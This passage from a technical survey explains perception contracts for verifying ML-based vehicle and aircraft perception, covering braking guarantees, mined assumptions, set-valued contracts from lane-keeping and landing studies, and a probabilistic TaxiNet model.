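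Testing one guarantee may provide little evidence for the other. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested an emergency-braking method in simulations in which the vehicle ahead brakes. The method missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. But the tests included just 18 cases in which the car had no need to brake, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the car braked in 4 of them. Miao and colleagues address needless braking with a soft requirement that their correction interfere as little as possible, which rules out the trivial solution of always braking. In the scenarios that the correction made safe, it increased completion time by 2.8% on average.

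### Three forms of guarantee

The table shows three ways to state what the braking car needs at 20 m/s: a limit on the error, a limit on consecutive misses, and a detection rate.

| Form | Example guarantee | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Error bound | Every 0.1 seconds, a distance at most 7 m too high | A proof that the car always stops in time |
| Limit on consecutive misses | At most 2 misses in a row; every reported distance at most 3 m too high | A proof that the car always stops in time |
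| Detection rate | For an obstacle 26 to 28 m away, an estimate above 35 m or no estimate in fewer than 1 case in 1,000 | A limit on the expected number of collisions |

An error bound is the simplest form of contract to use in a proof, but it allows no misses, so a real detector is unlikely to meet it. A limit on consecutive misses is more realistic. The car travels another vT metres with each miss, or 2 metres at 20 m/s, so the permitted overestimate drops from 7 metres to 5 with one miss, 3 with two and 1 with three. If the reported distances are exact, the car can tolerate 26 misses in a row at 10 m/s, 3 at 20 m/s and none at 22 m/s.

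*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) suggests relaxing a requirement that is too strict for every frame, so that the system must classify an object correctly in at least 4 out of 5 frames. The proof depends on how those five frames are chosen. If the rule applies to any five consecutive frames, the detector never misses twice in a row, and the braking car can tolerate an overestimate of up to 5 metres. If it applies to separate blocks of five, the detector can miss the last frame of one block and the first of the next, and the car can tolerate an overestimate of only 3 metres.

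Many systems pass detections to a tracker, which keeps track of an object for a while after the detector loses it. *The missing link* (2021) derives a limit on consecutive misses for a car that is approaching a stopped vehicle and running its detector at 10 frames a second. The tracker drops the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash, so the critical number is 14. The paper also requires a separate argument that the listed error patterns include every misperception that could cause a crash. A limit on misses, for instance, does not rule out a detector that detects the vehicle in every frame but places it 20 metres too far away. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same figures and counts a miss as hazardous only if the vehicle is in a defined region of interest.

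A detection rate is the easiest form to estimate from data and also the easiest to misuse. At 20 m/s, the braking car receives at least four estimates between 35 and 26 metres from the obstacle, and it fails to stop in time only if all of them are missing or too high. If each estimate fails in 1 case in 1,000, all four fail in 1 case in a trillion when the failures are independent, but in 1 case in 1,000 when they always fail together, for example because the obstacle is the colour of the road. Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the failure probability of the single most reliable estimate as an upper limit on the probability that all of them fail, because consecutive frames are clearly related and independence can't be assumed. In their example, a car meets fewer than 1 obstacle per 100 kilometres and fails to react to fewer than 1 in 1,000, so it has fewer than 1 collision per 100,000 kilometres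 on average.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) similarly starts from a safety objective, for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure, because the pilots are also looking out for the signs, and the acceptable rate is 1 in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this rate among the possible causes, allows for an average of two signs per flight, and arrives at an acceptable failure probability of 2 in 10,000 for the learned component. The component examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if enough of them contain a detection. Pai derives the required number of detections and the acceptable miss rate per image from the safety objective.

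Here too, the acceptable miss rate depends heavily on whether misses are independent. Suppose the component must detect a sign in at least 6 of 12 images. If misses are independent, it can miss the sign in 12% of images and still meet the target. If it either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all of them, the acceptable miss rate is 0.02%, which is 600 times lower.

A rate also depends on how often each situation occurs. Pai points out that once a network has stopped learning, it always gives the same answer to the same input, so its "failure probability" is the share of inputs on which it fails, weighted by how often they occur. Suppose a detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 overall, but all the misses happen at night, when the car meets 1% of its obstacles. At night, the detector misses 1 in 10. A contract with a detection rate therefore has to include the mix of situations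 in its assumption or give a separate rate for each situation. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends specifying the detection range for each scenario, along with limits on uncertainty and timing.

### Contracts on machine-learning library calls

Software engineers also use "contract" for rules about calling a machine-learning library correctly. *What kinds of contracts do ML APIs need?* (Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) collects 413 such rules from Stack Overflow questions about TensorFlow, Scikit-learn, Keras and PyTorch. Most restrict a single argument or the order of calls, such as training a model before using it to make predictions.

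*Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs* (Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2023) added 15 contracts to Keras. One of them stops training and warns the programmer if the training data's values span too wide a range (the data is not normalised). In a digit classifier, that mistake and two others reduced accuracy on the training data from 99% to under 10% without causing a crash. The contracts caught 259 of 272 faulty programs and raised false alarms on 18 of 257 correct ones.

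These contracts are useful during development, but they do not describe what the trained network will do on the road. One Keras contract comes closer than most because it checks whether validation loss is rising while training loss falls, but a network can pass this check and still miss a vehicle 27 metres ahead. Khairunnesa and colleagues say that they did not set out to check the reliability of machine-learning systems.

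### Finding where perception matters

The braking car is simple enough to analyse with a formula. For a more complicated system, engineers can use simulation to find the situations in which perception errors are dangerous. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) simulate the system twice, replacing the learned classifier first with one that is always right and then with one that is always wrong. The region of uncertainty consists of the starting conditions that are safe with the first and unsafe with the second. Outside this region, the system either fails even with perfect perception or is safe even when the classifier is always wrong.

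The method then searches for images in this region that the real network misclassifies, and simulates the whole system with those errors to see whether they cause a collision. To keep the search manageable, it varies only a few properties of each image, such as the brightness and the position of the car ahead.

Suppose the braking car also has a perfect radar that triggers full braking at 30 metres. With a perfect camera, the car is safe up to about 22.5 m/s. If the camera never detects anything, the radar still keeps the car safe up to about 20.8 m/s. The camera therefore affects safety only between these two speeds, which narrows the search to that range.

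Dreossi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated emergency-braking system that uses a camera only for obstacles more than 30 metres away. AlexNet, an image classifier, failed to recognise a car in the middle of the road in some dark images. One of these errors caused a collision when the simulated vehicle started at 25 mph, 40 metres from the car ahead, but starting at the same speed from 45 metres was harmless. A second classifier misclassified a car less than 5 metres away, which had no effect because the system does not use the camera at that distance.

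The method finds failures but does not prove there are none, as the paper acknowledges. The search covers only the image properties that someone chose to vary. An always-wrong classifier is also not necessarily the worst case. If a car releases its brakes whenever the obstacle disappears from view, a detector that sees the obstacle only intermittently may cause failures that would not appear with an always-right or always-wrong one.

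### Mining assumptions from simulation models

A simulation can also produce the missing condition itself. Finding it by hand is tedious, as *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) observes. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, start with a requirement on the output of a model and search for a condition on its input that is sufficient to meet it:

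1. Simulate the model with many random inputs, and label each input good or bad depending on whether the output meets the requirement.
2. Try logical formulas in order of length, fitting the numbers in each one, until a formula separates the good inputs from the bad ones accurately enough.
3. Search for an input that satisfies the formula but leads to a bad output. If the search finds one, add it to the bad inputs and return to step 2.

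The algorithm was tested on a model of an automatic transmission, with the requirement that the engine stay below 4,500 revolutions per minute and the vehicle below 120 mph. From 300 training runs, it learned in 28 seconds that the throttle must stay below about 40.4 during a certain part of the run. This formula correctly classified 98% of another 300 runs.

To use the method for perception, an engineer can treat the estimation error as the input to a model of the car and its controller. The condition that the algorithm learns is an assumption of the controller, and it becomes the guarantee that the perception component has to provide. For the braking car, this should give roughly the limit of 7 metres at 20 m/s. The method is more useful when the controller is a large Simulink model and nobody can write down the formula. (Other researchers have generated assumptions automatically for taxiing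 aircraft and learned perception contracts from images, as later sections describe.)

A mined assumption may be too weak, because step 3 can miss a bad input. The 2021 work on generating assumptions addresses this with its tool EPIcuRus, which uses a model checker to prove that the model meets its requirement whenever the assumption holds. A mined assumption may also be too strong. In a test model that Mohammadinejad and colleagues built, the output was bad if a second signal turned negative within 3 seconds of the first. The algorithm learned a limit of 5 seconds, possibly because the training runs contained no examples between 3 and 5. For a perception component, an error like this would require more accuracy than the car needs.

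An engineer can sometimes avoid the problem by analysing the whole loop. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) consider it difficult to obtain assumptions that fit verification tools. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, they instead proved that a simple model of a car controlled by a neural network stays near its path. The proof was possible because the network's only inputs were two numbers, the car's distance and angle from the path, rather than images.

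### Where derivations go wrong

The braking calculation assumes that the car can decelerate at 8 m/s², which requires a dry road with good grip, but a car usually cannot measure the grip of the road 30 metres ahead. If the road is wet and the car decelerates at only 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so it hits the obstacle even with perfect perception. The designer can replace the dry-road condition with one that the car can detect, such as whether the wipers are on, or use the lower deceleration from the start. Using the lower deceleration reduces the highest safe speed with perfect perception from 22.5 to 17.9 m/s.

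*CUBICS* (2026) gives a component a separate contract for each combination of conditions, such as rain with high wind, and treats the assumption as a belief about which combination currently applies. This makes uncertainty about the conditions explicit, but if the belief comes from another learned component, such as a rain detector, that component needs a contract too.

At 22 m/s, the contract requires a detector that never misses a frame and never overestimates distance by more than 1.55 metres. No component can meet that guarantee, which is a reason to change the system. Slowing to 20 m/s raises the permitted error to 7 metres. Raising the braking threshold to 40 metres allows an error of 6.55 metres at the original speed, but the car will also brake for objects farther away, including some it would have passed safely. Doubling the rate of estimates raises the permitted error to only 2.65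 metres.

A second sensor can also make the requirement more realistic. One engineer whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed described this as a way to get reasonable requirements on every perception component. If two sensors each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But their failures may not be independent, because conditions such as fog can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

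**Contracts whose assumption never holds.** A contract requires nothing of a component when its assumption is false, so a contract whose assumption can never hold is worthless. This can happen when a team combines conditions from several suppliers. Suppose a camera's contract assumes bright daylight and an infrared sensor's contract assumes darkness. If the team combines these assumptions, every component satisfies the resulting contract and every test will pass. Automatic mining has the same weakness, because a search for counterexamples will never refute an assumption that no input satisfies. Mohammadinejad and colleagues point to earlier work on measuring this problem, known as input vacuity.

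A simple check is to calculate how much of the driving time in recorded drives satisfies the assumption. If none does, the assumption is probably contradictory. If 60% does, the contract guarantees nothing for the other 40%, and the designer has to keep the car off the road in those conditions or find another way to make it safe.

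## Building a set-valued abstraction of a perception component

A single error bound, such as the 7 metres that the braking car can tolerate, applies in every state, but the error a system can tolerate and the error its network makes usually both vary with the state. A perception contract allows for both kinds of variation. It is a set-valued map M that meets the two conditions from the first section: conformance (the real estimates lie in M(x) throughout the operating conditions) and correctness (any estimate in M(x) keeps the system in its invariant R).

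Correctness involves only the plant f, the controller g and the map M. Engineers have the first two as formulas or code and choose M themselves, so a solver can check correctness. Conformance involves the real component h, and therefore the camera and the weather. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), who introduced the term in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, conclude that nobody can prove conformance, because no formal specification links images to true states. Engineers can only test it, by putting the system in a known state x, recording the estimate and checking whether it lies in M(x).

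Enlarging M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder. Hsieh and colleagues make each set as large as safety allows, then measure how many real estimates fall inside. Astorga and colleagues look for a correct contract that contains every harmless estimate in their data. Li and colleagues choose a target rate of conformance, then narrow the operating conditions until the proof succeeds.

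### How much error each state tolerates

In the toy lane-keeping example, an estimate z moves the car from offset x to x − z/2. The car therefore stays in R, the region within 1 metre of the lane centre, exactly when z lies between 2x − 2 and 2x + 2.

| True offset x | Permitted estimates | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −2 to 2 m | −2 to 2 m |
| 0.5 m | −1 to 3 m | −1.5 to 2.5 m |
| 1 m | 0 to 4 m | −1 to 3 m |

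The first section allowed errors of up to 1 metre everywhere. That bound is correct, but it rejects many harmless estimates. At the edge of R, the estimate can safely exaggerate the offset by up to 3 metres, because the car then moves back across the lane. It can safely understate the offset by only 1 metre.

Astorga and colleagues define the largest such set, which contains every pair of a true value and an estimate for which acting on the estimate preserves the invariant. Every perception contract is a subset of it. In the toy example, two inequalities describe the whole set. For a real vehicle, the set may have no usable formula, so the engineer looks for a simpler subset.

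A pair belongs to the largest set only if the estimate is harmless in every configuration consistent with the true position, including every speed. In one simulated image, the lane-detection network LaneNet recognised only two lanes of a three-lane road, so the car kept its heading when it should have steered right. Keeping its heading preserved the invariant at low speed but violated it at higher speed. A contract must reject such an estimate even if the car was driving slowly.

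The main theorem of Astorga and colleagues also assumes that the model of the vehicle and its surroundings covers everything the real ones can do, apart from the images. If the model allows for only a limited skid and an icy road causes a larger one, the car may leave its lane even though every perception estimate conforms.

### Fitting a centre and enlarging the set

Hsieh and colleagues construct the map in four steps:

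1. Divide the states into cells, each covering a small range of positions and headings.
2. In each cell, collect pairs of true values z* and network estimates z, and fit a line z ≈ Az* + b by linear regression. The line gives the centre of the set for each state.
3. Have an optimiser find the harmful estimate closest to the centre, where "harmful" means that it would take the system out of the invariant from some state in the cell. The radius of the set is slightly less than this distance.
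4. Write the sets, the controller and the vehicle dynamics as C code, and have the program verifier CBMC check that every step preserves the invariant.

Suppose the toy car's network gives an average estimate of 0.9x + 0.2. In the cell from 0.5 to 1 metre, the closest harmful estimates are just over 1.1 metres below this average, when the car is at the edge of R. M(x) therefore contains all estimates within 1.1 metres of 0.9x + 0.2. A single cell covering all of R would allow a radius of only 0.7 metres, while a cell from 0.5 to 0.75 metres would allow 1.375 metres. Smaller cells permit larger sets because the worst state in a cell determines the radius for the whole cell.

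Step 2 lets the set follow a network's systematic bias. Step 4 is needed because step 3 rules out harmful estimates using mathematical formulas, while the vehicle runs code that may differ from them. For instance, the formula for the steering angle contains the arctangent of a quotient, which C programs normally compute with a different function that can handle a denominator of zero.

The recorded estimates determine the centre of each set but not its radius. The construction does not ensure that the network's estimates fall inside the sets, so Hsieh and colleagues measure the share of test estimates that do, which they call precision. They warn against reading precision as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because they sampled states and environments uniformly, and these are not uniformly distributed in real driving.

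### The lane-keeping vehicle and the crop-row robot

The first test system was a Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle, simulated in Gazebo. LaneNet marks the lane lines in each image, and further code converts them into the vehicle's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The Stanley controller, a standard steering rule, computes the steering angle from these two values. The lane was 4 metres wide, and the cells covered positions up to 1.2 metres from its centre and headings up to 15 degrees from its direction. Hsieh and colleagues collected at least 300 images per cell on two-, four- and six-lane roads, by day and at dawn, and compared divisions into 40, 80 and 160 cells.

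The second system was CropFollow, a farm robot that drives between two rows of plants. It uses ResNet-18, a common image network, to estimate its distance and angle from the center line between them. The simulated fields contained corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two.

With 160 cells, the sets contained more than 90% of LaneNet's estimates in several cells but almost none in others. The worst cells were around the lane centre and along a band where the car was to one side of the centre but already pointing back towards it.

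These are among the safest states, and the invariant caused the failures there. Hsieh and colleagues required that the tracking error, which combines offset and heading, never grow from one step to the next. In the toy example, this means the new offset may not be larger than the old one. At an offset of 0.1 metres, only estimates between 0 and 0.4 metres meet that requirement, and at the exact centre only a perfect estimate does. The researchers also tried two other measures of tracking error without changing LaneNet. When they used offset alone, the failures moved to a band around zero offset, and with the third measure they shrank to a spot around the centre.

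The crop-row robot showed the same pattern. Its sets also matched poorly in two corners of the range, where the robot was close to violating the invariant.

Astorga and colleagues, who studied the same two systems, relaxed the invariant to let the tracking error grow as long as it stays below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 metres, any estimate from −1 to 1 metre is allowed when the toy car is at the lane centre, where previously only a perfect estimate was. The car can move slightly away from the centre, but it still never reaches the lane boundary.

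### Learning a formula from counterexamples

A set with a centre and a radius has to extend equally far in every direction, which fits badly when only errors to one side are dangerous. Astorga and colleagues use logical formulas instead, which can describe sets of many shapes:

1. Collect pairs of true values and estimates, and label each pair safe or unsafe depending on whether acting on the estimate preserves the invariant.
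2. Train a decision tree that separates the safe pairs from the unsafe ones without a single mistake. The tree is a formula made of comparisons such as "distance error below 0.2".
3. Have an optimiser search for a pair that satisfies the formula but violates the invariant.
4. If it finds one, add it to the unsafe pairs and return to step 2. If not, the formula is a perception contract.

Suppose the toy network's recorded errors in the cell from 0.5 to 1 metre range from −0.4 to 0.6 metres. All of these are safe, so the first tree accepts every error. The optimiser then finds an unsafe case, in which a true offset of 0.9 metres and an estimate of −0.5 would take the car to 1.15 metres. The error is −1.4 metres. The learner places its limits halfway between safe and unsafe examples, so it sets a lower limit of −0.9. The optimiser next finds that a true offset of 0.5 with an estimate of 4 would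 take the car to −1.5 metres. This error is 3.5 metres, so the learner adds an upper limit of 2.05. The next search finds no unsafe case, so the contract permits errors from −0.9 to 2.05 metres in this cell.

The real formulas are harder to read, and Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write them by hand. One applies when the vehicle is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the lane centre and heading back towards it at 6 to 9 degrees. If the distance error in metres and the heading error in radians add up to less than 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees. Sums from 0.163 up to 0.415 are permitted only under an extra condition. Neither error has a lower limit, which makes sense because negative errors make the controller steer harder towards the centre, and at 2.8 metres per second the vehicle travels only 14 centimetres before the next estimate.

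The lane-keeping data consisted of 24,144 pairs in 40 regions. LaneNet's estimates were all safe in 22 regions under the strict invariant and in 30 under the relaxed one. The other ten regions contained real failures. When the vehicle was near the edge of its range and pointing outwards, LaneNet often failed and the controller steered the vehicle off the road. A correct contract for such a region has to exclude these unsafe estimates, so LaneNet does not conform to it.

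With the relaxed invariant and speeds from 2.5 to 3 metres per second, the method found contracts for all 40 regions. It took about 5 minutes on average for regions where all the data was safe and 15 minutes for the others. It also found contracts for all 25 regions for the crop-row robot, using 7,733 pairs. The table compares the method with the earlier construction on the lane-keeping vehicle at a constant speed. In the table, "safe regions" are those where all the training estimates were safe.

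| | Centre and radius (Hsieh and colleagues) | Decision tree (Astorga and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a result | 40 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 5.3 s | 97.6 s |
| Safe training estimates included, safe regions | 94.7% | 99.98% |
| Safe training estimates included, other regions | 50.9% | 100% |
| Test estimates classified correctly, safe regions | 96.4% | 99.9% |
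| Test estimates classified correctly, other regions | 56.8% | 96.6% |

The decision trees fit much better, especially where LaneNet makes dangerous errors, but they took almost 20 times as long and failed in seven regions. The trees' averages presumably exclude those regions, which makes the trees look somewhat better than they are.

The last two rows also measure how well the contracts recognise danger, rather than conformance. A contract classifies an estimate correctly if it accepts a harmless one or rejects a harmful one. In 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each, the contracts for the relaxed invariant classified 88.6% of estimates correctly in the regions with real failures. This figure would stay high even if LaneNet produced many harmful estimates.

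Even the part of the method that a solver can check may be left without a strict proof. The optimiser, Gurobi, approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns false counterexamples, which Astorga and colleagues filter out with Z3, a logic solver. If Gurobi returns only false counterexamples, the program accepts the contract, though they acknowledge that this does not strictly prove it. A team that relies on such a contract should check the final formula with a second verifier.

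### Narrowing the conditions: landing aircraft and racing drones

Both constructions take the operating conditions as given. If the network fails in heavy fog and the conditions include heavy fog, no contract can satisfy both requirements. Li and colleagues developed an algorithm, DaRePC, that also searches for conditions in which a contract exists:

1. Sample states and conditions, fit the centre of M(x) by regression, and fit a radius that covers a chosen share of the recorded estimates.
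2. Compute all the states that the system can reach with M in the loop.
3. If they all meet the requirement, return M and the current conditions. If at some moment none of them do, return the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the starting states into smaller groups, remove the conditions in which estimates are furthest from the truth, and return to step 1.

Here the data determines the radius, and step 2 checks correctness. Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually stops if the system meets or violates the requirement by some margin and the sets M(x) shrink to the component's actual output as the range of conditions narrows to a single condition.

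In the first case study, an aircraft descends towards a runway from a height of 120 metres, starting 2.3 kilometres away. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft has to stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point, or abort the landing. In the second case study, a drone flies through a sequence of gates in a photorealistic simulation of a laboratory. Its perception component is a particle filter, which maintains many guesses about the drone's position and keeps those that fit the latest image.

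| | Landing | Drone gates |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, angle of the sun | Fog, ambient light |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on sampled states | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Flights that met the requirement, inside the final conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
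| Flights that violated it, outside them | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The target for the drone was lower because its perception was very sensitive to the conditions. The last row suggests that the algorithm mostly removed conditions that are actually dangerous. But three flights outside the final conditions met the requirement, so we can conclude only that the proof did not cover the removed conditions.

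For the landing system, the algorithm removed much of the range with very dim or very bright ambient light, as expected. It also removed an area where the ambient light was close to normal and the sun stood at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (roughly 14 to 23 degrees). Glare from the low sun made the runway so bright that the network could not find its points. At the same sun angles but in dim ambient light, the system worked reliably because the sun made up for the missing light. Separate limits on brightness and sun angle would therefore either include the glare conditions or exclude conditions in which the system works.

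Those results apply to aircraft that start between 118 and 122 metres above the ground. When Li and colleagues widened this range to 100–140 metres, the algorithm returned a counterexample. All 30 simulated landings from the states and conditions the algorithm identified violated the requirement. The simulations matter because a computed counterexample is certain to be real only if the component conforms to M.

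### Choosing cells and conditions

Finer cells improve the fit because a straight line describes the network better over a short interval and because fewer cells contain a state that forces a small radius. They also need more data. At 300 images per cell, the 160 cells of the lane-keeping study require 48,000 images. Adding speed as a third variable with ten intervals would raise this to 480,000. A grid with ten intervals for each of the drone's 12 state variables would have a trillion cells, so a system of that size needs a centre and radius that vary smoothly with the state.

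Cells can differ in size. Hsieh and colleagues suggest making them smaller near the lane centre, where the permitted error changes fastest. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes dividing the states into regions that separate large errors from small ones. Its successor, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, uses a genetic algorithm to choose the boundaries. For each region, it computes an error bound that holds over a complete run with a chosen confidence.

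More regions also complicate the proof, because when the set of reachable states overlaps several regions, the verifier must follow each one separately, and the number of branches can grow quickly. The successor therefore merges similar branches, which makes the result less exact but keeps the computation manageable. It produced much smaller reachable sets than an earlier method, whose error bounds varied with time instead of state, in tests on a simple simulated car with a camera and a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner.

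Narrower operating conditions make estimates more consistent. Hsieh and colleagues found that more estimates fell inside the same sets when they tested only on two-lane roads. In one experiment with the landing system, six rounds of refinement raised conformance from 85.9% to 89.1% but removed more than a fifth of the 80,000 samples. Each excluded condition also restricts when the machine can operate. An aircraft that is not allowed to land in glare has to recognise the glare in time, and an airline may not want a landing system that works only in a narrow range of weather and light.

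An engineer can usually tell what is wrong with an abstraction by comparing the proof, the measured conformance and simulations with the real component:

| Proof | Real estimates | Real system in simulation | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Nearly all inside M | Safe | Sets too loose | Finer cells, or shapes that allow more error on the harmless side |
| Succeeds | Many outside M | Safe | Sets too tight, often because the invariant is too strict | Relax the invariant |
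| Succeeds | Many outside M | Unsafe | The component is not good enough in these states | Retrain it, or exclude the states or conditions |
| Succeeds | Nearly all inside M | Safe, but only in a few conditions | Operating conditions too narrow | Improve the component or the controller |

The map should also show where conformance fails, because a high average can hide a cell in which every estimate falls outside the abstraction's set. The data has to cover the whole invariant. In Astorga and colleagues' lane-keeping study, the images covered headings up to 15 degrees, but the relaxed invariant on its own allows headings of more than 50 degrees. A complete proof would have to show that the vehicle's heading never exceeds 15 degrees, or extend the contract to larger headings.

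### Whether the problem has only moved

Nobody can write the specification that this approach replaces, but it may seem no better to rely on a conformance claim that nobody can prove. The measurements partly support this objection, because the safety theorem requires every estimate in a run to conform, and none of these components came close to that. Each simulated landing produced about 1,000 estimates, so even at 98.6% conformance, an average of 14 fell outside the contract, and the theorem did not apply to a typical landing.

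All 30 landings still met the requirement, and 29 stayed within the computed reachable states. This is likely because smooth motion tolerates an occasional bad estimate, as the first section explained, but the proof contains no such argument. Lapses did more harm in the cruise control of Miao and colleagues, whose contract maps an estimate back to the possible true states. (*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) similarly assigns an error bound to each estimate.) In the cruise control, the inferred set contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data, and Miao and colleagues note that no method that learns the sets from data can guarantee full conformance.

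However, conformance is much easier to test than the missing specification. Anyone who has an image and the true position of the vehicle can check whether the estimate lies in M(x), and a single failure refutes the claim and identifies a state and a condition in which it is false. The claim also requires less than accuracy everywhere, since it covers only states in the invariant and rules out only errors that would invalidate the proof. The objection is therefore a good reason not to call these vehicles proven safe, but the contracts can still be used as specifications for testing.

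What such tests can establish depends on the number of samples, which a later section covers, and on what the testers vary. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the environmental factors that matter most. Li and colleagues point out that their conformance measurements hold only if operating conditions follow the same distribution as the samples. All four case studies took place in simulators, where the true state is known exactly. On a real road, testers need a second, more accurate way to measure it.

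Better camera models could let a verifier prove part of the conformance claim. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) works with scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs that together form a three-dimensional picture of a place. Its algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the colour of every pixel over a range of camera positions. A network verifier could then check the estimates for all images within those bounds, if the bounds are tight enough and the network is small enough. Moving the camera can change which blob is in front, and allowing for every possible order makes the bounds looser. As with the generator networks in the second section, the team would still need real images to show that the reconstructed scene matches the real place.

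## Building a probabilistic abstraction from measured errors

A set-valued abstraction treats an estimate that occurs once in a thousand images like one that occurs every time. If the rare estimate is harmful, the proof fails when the engineer includes it in M(x), and the component does not conform when the engineer leaves it out. A probabilistic abstraction includes the estimate along with its probability. It replaces the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate in each true state. An engineer can use this table with the controller and the plant to compute the probability that the system fails within a given time.

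### Three steps with a two-by-two table

Suppose an aircraft taxis along a centre line and is always in one of two states, centred or near the edge of the taxiway. Testers take 1,000 images in each state and count how often the network reports each state. Engineers call the table of these counts a confusion matrix.

| True state | Reported as centred | Reported as near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Centred | 900 | 100 |
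| Near the edge | 200 | 800 |

Dividing each count by 1,000 gives the probabilities. The aircraft starts in the centre. After a correct report, the controller keeps the aircraft in the centre or brings it back there. If the report is wrong when the aircraft is in the centre, the controller steers it to the edge. If the report is wrong when the aircraft is at the edge, the controller carries straight on and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

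| After step | Centred | Near the edge | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.873 | 0.089 | 0.038 |

Each row is calculated from the one above. In step 2, for example, the aircraft is centred with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89, and off the taxiway with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. After three steps, the probability that it has failed is 3.8%. A worst-case proof would show only that failure is possible, because both estimates can occur in both states.

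A model of this kind is a Markov chain, so the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Programs called probabilistic model checkers do the same arithmetic for chains with many thousands of states.

### The TaxiNet study

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading relative to it. On 11,108 images from the industrial partner, the estimates were off by an average of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees.

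The researchers divided the distances from 8 metres left to 8 metres right into five zones, each 3.2 metres wide, and the headings from −35 to 35 degrees into three zones. They then counted how often the network reported each zone. For the heading, the counts were:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
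| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The network recognised a heading to the left in 95.7% of images, but a heading to the right in only 51.6%. The researchers suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference. They made a similar table for distance and, to keep the model simple, treated errors in distance and heading as independent. They did not have to look inside the network, so the model's size depends on the number of zones, not the number of neurons.

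They combined the tables with simple models of the controller and the aircraft in PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and computed the probabilities of two failures:

- The aircraft leaves the taxiway: P=? [F (|cte| > 8 m)]
- The aircraft turns too far: P=? [F (|he| > 35°)]

In this notation, P=? stands for the probability to be computed, F means "at some point", cte is the distance from the line and he is the heading. The aircraft starts on the line, heading straight. The system only steers between one waypoint and the next, so a short run is enough.

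The study presents its results as graphs, but the extended version of *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* prints the model's code. Multiplying out the probabilities in that code gives about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway and a 1.7% chance of turning too far within three moves, rising to about 7.1% and 8.6% within nine. No airport would accept these rates, but the system was at an early stage. The partner was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities, and began retraining the network in response to the tables.

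Because the table entries are estimates from a finite number of images, the researchers also computed confidence intervals with a tool called FACT. PRISM, which they used for the main analysis, needed less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30, while FACT could not get beyond a horizon of 4 (three moves) within two hours.

### Zones and missing observations

The choice of zones strongly affects the result. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the same model with three distance zones instead of five. Multiplying out its probabilities gives a 13% probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within three moves, compared with 0.9% for the five-zone model.

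The main reason is that a sideways move always takes the aircraft one zone over. With three zones, a move covers about 5.3 metres, and two moves can take the aircraft from the centre off the taxiway. With five zones, a move covers 3.2 metres, and leaving the taxiway from the centre takes three moves. Neither percentage can therefore be applied to a real aircraft until somebody has checked how far it travels sideways in one step. A team should at least repeat the calculation with finer zones to see whether the result converges.

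Wide zones also hide differences within a zone, because the table averages over all positions in it. The table is therefore right only if the aircraft's positions within each zone are distributed in operation as they were in the test images. The table also counts harmless errors at the boundary between zones like any others. For example, an aircraft 1.5 metres from the line counts as centred and one at 1.7 metres does not, so a network that confuses the two is recorded as making an error.

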